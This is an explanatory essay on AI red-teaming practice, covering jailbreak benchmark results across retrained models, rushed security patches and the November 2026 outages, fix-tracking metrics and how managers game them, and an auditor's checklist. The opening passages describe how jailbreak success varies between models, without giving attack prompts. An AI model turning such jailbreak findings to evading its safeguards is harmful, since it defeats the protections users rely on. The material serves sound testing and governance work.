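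Retraining can change which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 4.7 per cent of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and another 6.7 per cent hardly ever worked on any. For the remaining 89 per cent, success depended on the model or on chance. A retrained model may therefore resist every attack in the ticket but be open to others that the old model resisted. Reliable jailbreaks also carried over less often to models built on a different base model. A company that changes its base model should look for new attacks, even if all the old ones fail.

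*PatchBench* (2026) offers a way to measure such side effects for one kind of repair, in which engineers alter a model's internal signals after training. It collects prompts that led a particular model to give clearly harmful help. Engineers can repair one of these failures and then check whether the model's answers to similar prompts have become worse.

Testers should also measure the failure rate under jailbreak attacks, because ordinary prompts can make a model look safer than it is. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent without jailbreaks to 18.65 per cent with them. Three systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, so the company should test its own model rather than rely on an industry average.

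Repeated rounds of safety training seem to help. *JailMeter* (2026) compares 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, and finds that newer models in a family tend to resist attacks better. But smaller models sometimes resisted only because they couldn't follow an attack's complicated instructions. If a company's small model passes for that reason, the flaw may appear when the company moves to a more capable one. Testers should repeat their checks whenever someone changes the model, its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use.

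### The outages of November 2026

Checking takes time, and the number of fixes has grown much faster than the number of people who can test them. The number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.

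If one fix in 500 breaks something important, an increase from 170 fixes a month to 1,400 raises the rate of such failures from about one every three months to nearly three a month, even if developers test each fix as carefully as before. Some fixes are probably tested less carefully. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full round of tests (The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026)).

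Many people blamed hurried patching for the mid-November outages at Microsoft, US air traffic control, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). The evidence is best for the banks and the NSA. In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026), the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that efforts to patch flaws in real time in response to AI were behind recent banking glitches. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal NSA communications system. Three anonymous sources said that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress the same explanation.

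JPMorgan Chase's public explanation was vaguer. Its spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*), which leaves open whether a recent patch introduced the bug. Bank executives also have a reason to prefer the patching explanation, since customers may more easily forgive an outage if the bank was trying to protect their money.

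The outages with the most detailed explanations fit the theory less well. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November because of a defect in a July update, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The update had passed its load tests, but these focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. Nothing triggered it for over three months. Then planned maintenance reduced capacity while Teams traffic and peak demand in North America increased the load, as Microsoft (2026) explained in its final report. November's rush can't have introduced a defect from July, although the July update may have been hurried too.

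A day later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a new router in Arkansas on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, a flawed fibre-optic line again caused trouble, but a technician "ultimately forced it through". The router set off a flood of messages that made radar and communications unstable at 17 key facilities (MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026)). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Both explanations concern an equipment upgrade, with no mention of a security flaw.

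Longer deadlines would probably not have prevented either of those outages. Microsoft needed to test on machines like the ones it used. The FAA had three weeks between the two attempts, but it needed a rule requiring technicians to stop when an installation goes wrong. The accounts from the banks and the NSA are a better argument for more time, but attackers can use that time as well.

A company can reduce this conflict by setting two deadlines for a dangerous flaw, as in the ticket for the medicine chatbot. Temporary protection is due within a day or two, and the permanent fix is due later so that staff can test it properly. Developers should then release the fix to a few machines first, and to more only if nothing breaks. If they have to stop the release, someone outside the product team should be able to extend the deadline briefly, so that nobody releases a bad patch just to be on time.

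They also need a way to undo old changes. Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly reverse the July update, because it was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update during the outage.

Most fixes don't need emergency treatment. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 1,363 flaws known to have been used by attackers among the 100,000 disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4 per cent. Even allowing for unnoticed attacks, that is far too few to justify routinely skipping tests. Former security officials warned in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime if staff aren't careful.

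Supporters of fast patching argue that an outage may be better than a successful attack. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. This is a good reason to accept some outages when attackers are already using a flaw, but a weak reason to rush a repair if the company can protect users another way in the meantime.

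### Five measures and an invented quarter

A company that only counts closed tickets can't tell whether its fixes work or whether it has fixed the dangerous flaws. Suppose a company has 120 findings to address during one quarter, all due by the end of it. Some are left over from earlier quarters and were already overdue when this one began. "Minor" here means low or medium severity, and "serious" means high or critical.

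| Findings | Total | Marked as fixed | Fixed by the deadline | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and minor | 90 | 86 | 84 | 4 |
| New and serious | 12 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Old and serious | 18 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 120 | 96 | 90 | 24 |

The company closed 80 per cent of its findings overall, including 96 per cent of the minor ones but only a third of the serious ones. Of the 24 findings still open, 20 are serious, and 15 of those were already overdue when the quarter began.

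Five measures give a fuller picture:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share fixed by deadline | Findings fixed by their original deadline ÷ all findings due | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% |
| Median age of open findings | The middle value when open findings are in order of days since the first report | (290 + 310) ÷ 2 = 300 days |
| Recurrence rate | Fixes that fail a repeat test after 30 days ÷ all fixes tested again | 12 ÷ 96 = 12.5% |
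| Share of risk acceptances past expiry | Acceptances past their expiry date without renewal ÷ all acceptances on the books | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Share of overrides recorded | Overrides with a signature and a written reason ÷ all overrides | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |

The 24 open findings have been open for a median of 300 days, halfway between the 12th at 290 days and the 13th at 310. Ten of the 24 are accepted risks, and four of those acceptances have expired.

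The recurrence rate also corrects the closure rate. Twelve of the 96 fixes failed when testers repeated the attacks a month later, so only 84 of the 120 flaws, or 70 per cent, stayed fixed. The company should work out each measure separately for serious findings. The share fixed by deadline is 75 per cent for all findings but only 20 per cent (6 of 30) for serious ones.

### How to improve the numbers without fixing anything

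Managers can improve each of these measures without making the product safer, and they have more reason to do so if their pay depends on the result.

| Measure | How to game it | How to catch this |
|---|---|---|
| Share fixed by deadline | Extend the deadlines, or close tickets before anyone checks the fix | Keep the original deadline; count only checked fixes |
| Median age of open findings | Close an old ticket and open a new one for the same flaw | Count from the first report, and publish the age of the oldest serious finding |
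| Recurrence rate | Retest only the easy fixes, or record a returning flaw as a new one | Let someone outside the product team choose which fixes to retest |
| Share of risk acceptances past expiry | Set expiry dates ten years away, or renew automatically | Publish how long acceptances last and how often managers renew them |
| Share of overrides recorded | Persuade the finder to withdraw the objection, so that no override appears to have happened | Compare launch dates with the serious findings open on those dates |

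The median age can also improve by accident. If 20 new minor findings arrive on the last day of the quarter, the company will have 44 open findings, 29 of them less than three months old. The median will drop from 300 days to under 90, although the 15 old serious flaws are still unfixed.

The most harmful way to game the fix rate is to find fewer flaws. If the same company had never looked for serious flaws, it would have recorded only the 90 minor ones, and the share fixed by deadline would have been 93 per cent instead of 75. The product would be more dangerous, because the ten serious flaws that the company did fix would still be there. A manager can get the same effect by delaying testers' access, cutting their computing power or assigning them to a harmless feature.

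The company should therefore publish how much testing it did alongside the results, including the hours spent and which parts of the product the testers examined. It can also track what share of serious flaws outsiders find first. If that share rises while the red team reports fewer flaws, the red team is probably missing more of them. The company can also plant a few harmless flaws in a test copy of the product, without telling the testers, and count how many they find. Planted flaws tend to be simpler than real ones, so a poor score is a clear warning, but a good score is only weak evidence that the testers would catch real flaws.

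### An outsider's checklist

An auditor, a regulator or someone considering a job on a red team may want to know whether the staff who find flaws have authority in practice. They will learn more by following particular findings and seeing who got their way when people disagreed than by reading policies, which describe what should happen.

The outsider should choose the cases, since a company will offer its best ones. The red team's original reports are a better starting point than the ticket system, which may not contain every finding. The company can black out the details of attacks, but it should leave the dates, severity ratings and job titles of the people who made each decision.

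| Document to request | Sign of real authority | Sign of authority on paper |
|---|---|---|
| History of severity ratings | Each change has a reason, from someone outside the product team | Ratings fall shortly before launches |
| Launch dates, with the serious findings open on each date | Some launches moved, and signed overrides explain the others | Products shipped with serious findings open and no explanation |
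| Finders' requests for staff, access and computing power, with the replies | The company granted many requests and explained its refusals | Replies came after the launch, or finders have stopped asking |
| Results of repeat tests | Someone other than the developer ran them, and some fixes failed | There are no results, or every fix passed |
| Requests to accept a risk | Senior managers refused some, or demanded better protection first | Managers signed every request |
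| Finders' appraisals before and after disputes | A manager outside the product team wrote them, and they stayed fair | Finders who objected got worse ratings or lost their projects |

Interviews can fill in what the documents leave out. The outsider should speak to people separately, without their managers, and ask about specific events:

- To a finder: "When did you last delay something, and how did your colleagues treat you afterwards?" "Which part of the product have you asked to test and not been allowed to?" "Who closed your last serious finding, and did you repeat the attack first?"
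- To a developer: "What other work did you put aside for your last safety fix, and who agreed to that?"
- To a product manager: "Which finding did you have to fix even though you thought it could wait?"
- To an executive: "When did you last overrule the safety staff, and where did you write down why?"

Comparing the answers is often more useful than any single one. If a product manager says the red team can stop a launch, but nobody on the red team can remember doing so, the power may exist only on paper. Or developers may fix serious flaws early because they know the red team would otherwise stop the launch. In that case, the tickets should show developers fixing serious findings well before launch dates, including some that the product manager had wanted to postpone.
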